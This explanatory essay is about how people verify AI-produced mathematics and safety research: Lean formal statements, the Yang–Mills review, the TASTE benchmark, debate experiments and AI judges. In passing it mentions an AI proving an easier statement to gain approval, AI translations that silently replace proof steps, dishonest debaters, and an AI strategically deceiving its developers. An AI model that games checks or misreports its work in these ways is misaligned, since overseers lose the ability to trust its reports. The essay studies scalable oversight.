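The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

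That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be vacuously true, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's theorem.

Checking a statement can take far less work than checking its proof. As noze points out, a reader checking OpenAI's earlier results has twelve formal statements to examine instead of 249 pages. V then depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof.

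Some statements are long, though. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of Lean to state, because Lean's trusted library doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but mistakes that made it too weak would also have made it easier to prove.

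A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem, so having Lean code doesn't mean the main theorem was machine-checked. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The written papers do need checking, since OpenAI has retracted three, none with Lean code, over a sign error.

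People can do part of this work in advance. If mathematicians agree on a formal statement before an AI starts, the AI can't get approval by proving an easier one, and people can use the same statement to check every later attempt. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-translated mathematics, warns that people still need to verify the statements, even though the kernel has checked the proofs.

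### Five experts check the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. The company gave the proof to five outside experts to check. One of them, Michael Douglas, had already translated a much simpler quantum field theory into Lean (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues 2026, *Formalization of QFT*).

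In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee wrote that a computer could confirm that the formal proof was valid. It was harder to determine whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. At first it had not, because the formal theorem said that a theory with certain properties exists, but the list of properties was slightly too short to guarantee that the theory was Yang–Mills. Similarly, proving that a number is odd does not prove that it is prime, since it could be 9. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the AI's construction passed them.

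So the review found a weakness in the statement but none in the construction. Rerunning the kernel would not have revealed this weakness, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. The committee also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on, another problem a kernel can't detect.

Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the experts released the Lean proof on 10 November, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, with part of the material still missing. If all five had worked full time on the check between those dates, it would have taken about 400 hours of work, which is very little for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The written version of the proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens,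 les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), so one expert reading ten pages a day would need nearly four months to finish it.

The committee kept the material private while it worked, which annoyed mathematicians who wanted to check the material themselves. Douglas and colleagues still think a short hold is useful, because a proof can then appear with an account of what it establishes. But they decided a group like theirs shouldn't set its own policy on delays, and on 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed.

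### Correct proofs that nobody understands

When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, apparently no human had understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Many of its citations were irrelevant, and the proof used a strange new construction. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was for, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

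If mathematicians had only the paper, they might need months to decide whether to believe it. The Lean version lets them accept the theorem before they work out the ideas.

But a correct Lean proof may not show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compare OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean proof and conclude that the two arguments don't correspond. When an AI translates a proof into Lean, it can replace a faulty step with a different one that works, without flagging the change. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the paper may learn one that is wrong.

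Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with Wentworth's halting example, a result about every possible text doesn't show that a typical one is hard to translate. Mathematicians write clear definitions, and the Yang–Mills committee was able to compare the formal statement with the standard one.

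Experts can sometimes check an AI's written argument quickly. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), a researcher who had spent a couple of years on one of the problems OpenAI solved guessed that he could check the AI's calculations in an afternoon. If checking takes 4 hours and he had worked on the problem for 4,000, V/C is about 0.001. He still wouldn't know why anyone would think of that approach. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote *Proofs and Prompts*, believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority and says he won't know they are true until he has studied them himself. That standard is reasonable for a mathematician who wants to understand the subject, but an engineer who only needs to use a theorem doesn't have to meet it.

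### Choosing between safety proposals

Research on AI safety rarely ends in a statement that a proof checker could verify. Someone proposes an experiment or a training method, and other researchers have to decide whether it is worth months of work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make such decisions by comparing their choices on 92 pairs of safety proposals with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that humans would match 77%.

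A score of 60% means getting about 55 of the 92 pairs right. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If five models guessed at random, at least one of them would do that well about 18% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that any model could tell which proposals the experts preferred.

Newer models have done no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored close to 50%. A score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers worse proposals, since guessing on 92 pairs will often produce a score anywhere between 40% and 60%. But Astra, a newer model from the company whose AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, did no better than guessing at matching experts' choices between AI safety proposals.

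The human figure of 77% matches the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees, but it is more impressive here because guessing would produce 50% agreement on pairs, compared with 62.5% at a conference that rejects most papers.

The accuracy we can infer from 77% agreement depends on why the experts agree. If one proposal in each pair really is better and two experts make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 77% of pairs when each is right about 87% of the time. But they could agree just as often if they had learned the same habits from the same teachers and those habits had nothing to do with which proposals work. Similarly, two radiologists who miss the same tumours would agree with each other and so look reliable.

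A model that judged proposals better than the experts would also lose marks wherever it disagreed with a wrong label. This has happened in physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague set out to build from problems that physicists had solved but never published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored nearly 90% on it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the test, reports that several answers first marked wrong were right, and that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Physicists could settle the matter by redoing the calculations, but to settle a disagreement about two safety proposals, somebody would have to carry out both. Even then, they might not know whether a project failed because the idea was bad or because they were unlucky.

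Measuring an AI's agreement with experts is still useful for some purposes. A laboratory might want an AI to sort proposals the way its senior staff would, so that they can read the most promising ones first. The test measures how closely the AI matches the staff's choices, but not whether those choices are good.

### Safety research with a measurable result

AI has done much better at safety research when a test could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

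Nobody had to judge in advance which ideas were promising, because researchers could apply a method to a model and measure how often the failure still occurred. Like checking a proof in Lean, this test uses computer time, and it lets an AI try many bad ideas to find a good one.

However, a measured improvement is weaker evidence than a proof. If an AI tries 1,000 worthless methods and each has a 1% chance of passing the test by luck, about ten will pass. A second test with new questions would rule out nearly all of those, but not a method that teaches the model to behave well on questions of this kind and badly elsewhere. People also have to check that the test measures what they care about, as they do with a formal statement in Lean, and this is harder for a word like "deception" than for a mathematical definition. Such a test may be unable to reveal the failure that worries Wentworth most,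 a capable AI strategically deceiving its developers.

Researchers could test experts' judgement on problems with measurable outcomes. They could ask experts and AI models which of two methods will reduce a failure more, then run both. Comparing the predictions with the results would show how often experts are right, not just how often they agree, though only for research with quick results.

### Critiques and debate

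AI might still help people judge work when no test exists. In early OpenAI studies, AI-written criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries in 2022 but did not clearly improve people's judgments of code in 2024.

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes an early test in which people played all the roles. Members of New York University's debating team argued for the right and wrong answers to questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The judges had to answer the questions but could see only the short passages that the debaters chose to quote.

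| | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy with debate | about 84% |
| Judges' accuracy with one adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer | about 74% |
| Questions on which judges with debate confidently chose the wrong answer | 6–7% |
| Length of a debate compared with a conversation with one adviser | 68% |

The confident errors matter most, because nobody knows to check them again. An unsure judge can refuse to decide, and Bowman wanted judges to do so unless they had fully satisfactory evidence. The judges still made confident errors after months of practice, several hours a week. The length comparison also counts words, not minutes, so it doesn't show whether judging a debate is quicker than reading the story.

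In a related experiment, Bowman's colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 to win debates before an AI judge. The trained debaters gained about 100 Elo points, enough to beat an untrained one about 64% of the time. The judge became more accurate as both the honest and dishonest debaters became more persuasive. That is encouraging, but both debate experiments are old and took their questions from short stories. Bowman also points out that debate can't help if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complicated for any person to follow.

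*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a more recent, though very informal, trial of AI critics in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez asked AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, where he had long had doubts about a calculation. The AI raised no false alarms, which is a big improvement on the radiology proofreader that raised five for every real error, although the tasks are very different. We don't know what share of the mistakes the AI caught, because nobody searched the other papers for ones it had missed. An author who wants to know that a paper contains no errors still has to read it all.

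### How much human checking an AI judge saves

To measure what AI judges miss, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight AI models judge one another's responses to multiple-choice questions with known answers. On questions with images, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and judged 70% of all responses correctly. The models it judged got between 27% and 64% of the questions right, so GPT-5.5 must have caught between 45% and 65% of their wrong answers.

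An AI judge can still help people estimate how often another AI is right, if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a judge accepts 92% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and it accepts 83.6% of an AI's answers overall. The AI's true accuracy is then

(0.836 − 0.50) / (0.92 − 0.50) = 80%.

But people have to check some answers themselves to find out that the judge's rates are 92% and 50%. Any error in those rates grows when they divide by the difference between them, which is only 0.42. With Choi and colleagues' formula we can compare the number of answers people would have to check with and without the judge, for an AI that is right 80% of the time:

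| Judge's catch rate | Right answers it rejects | Correct verdicts | Human checks needed, compared with using no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (accepts everything) | 0% | 80% | no number is enough |
| 50% | 8% | 84% | 3.6 times as many |
| 90% | 8% | 92% | 0.7 times as many |

The second judge makes more work for people than it saves, even though 84% of its verdicts are correct. In one such case found by Choi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave correct verdicts on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to text questions, yet using it would have required four times as many human checks as using no judge. GPT-5.5 answers about 80.5% of those questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. Of the 56 pairings of a judge with another model, only six saved any human checks on text questions, and none did on questions with images. The best pairing saved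 about 31%. These figures don't include the cost of running the judge.

An AI's own confidence was a more useful guide, even though most of the models were badly overconfident. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence, then checked a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 checks, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. When they checked the same number of answers from every group, the typical error rose to 4.6 points. Auditors who want to know how reliable an AI is overall therefore shouldn't spend most of their time on the few low-confidence answers.

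All of this requires some answers already known to be right or wrong, and people seldom have such answers for safety proposals. Even if they did, a judge as weak as the best model on TASTE would not help. If it accepted 60% of sound proposals and 40% of unsound ones, and half of all proposals were sound, people would have to check about 24 times as many proposals to measure its errors as to estimate the share of sound proposals without it.
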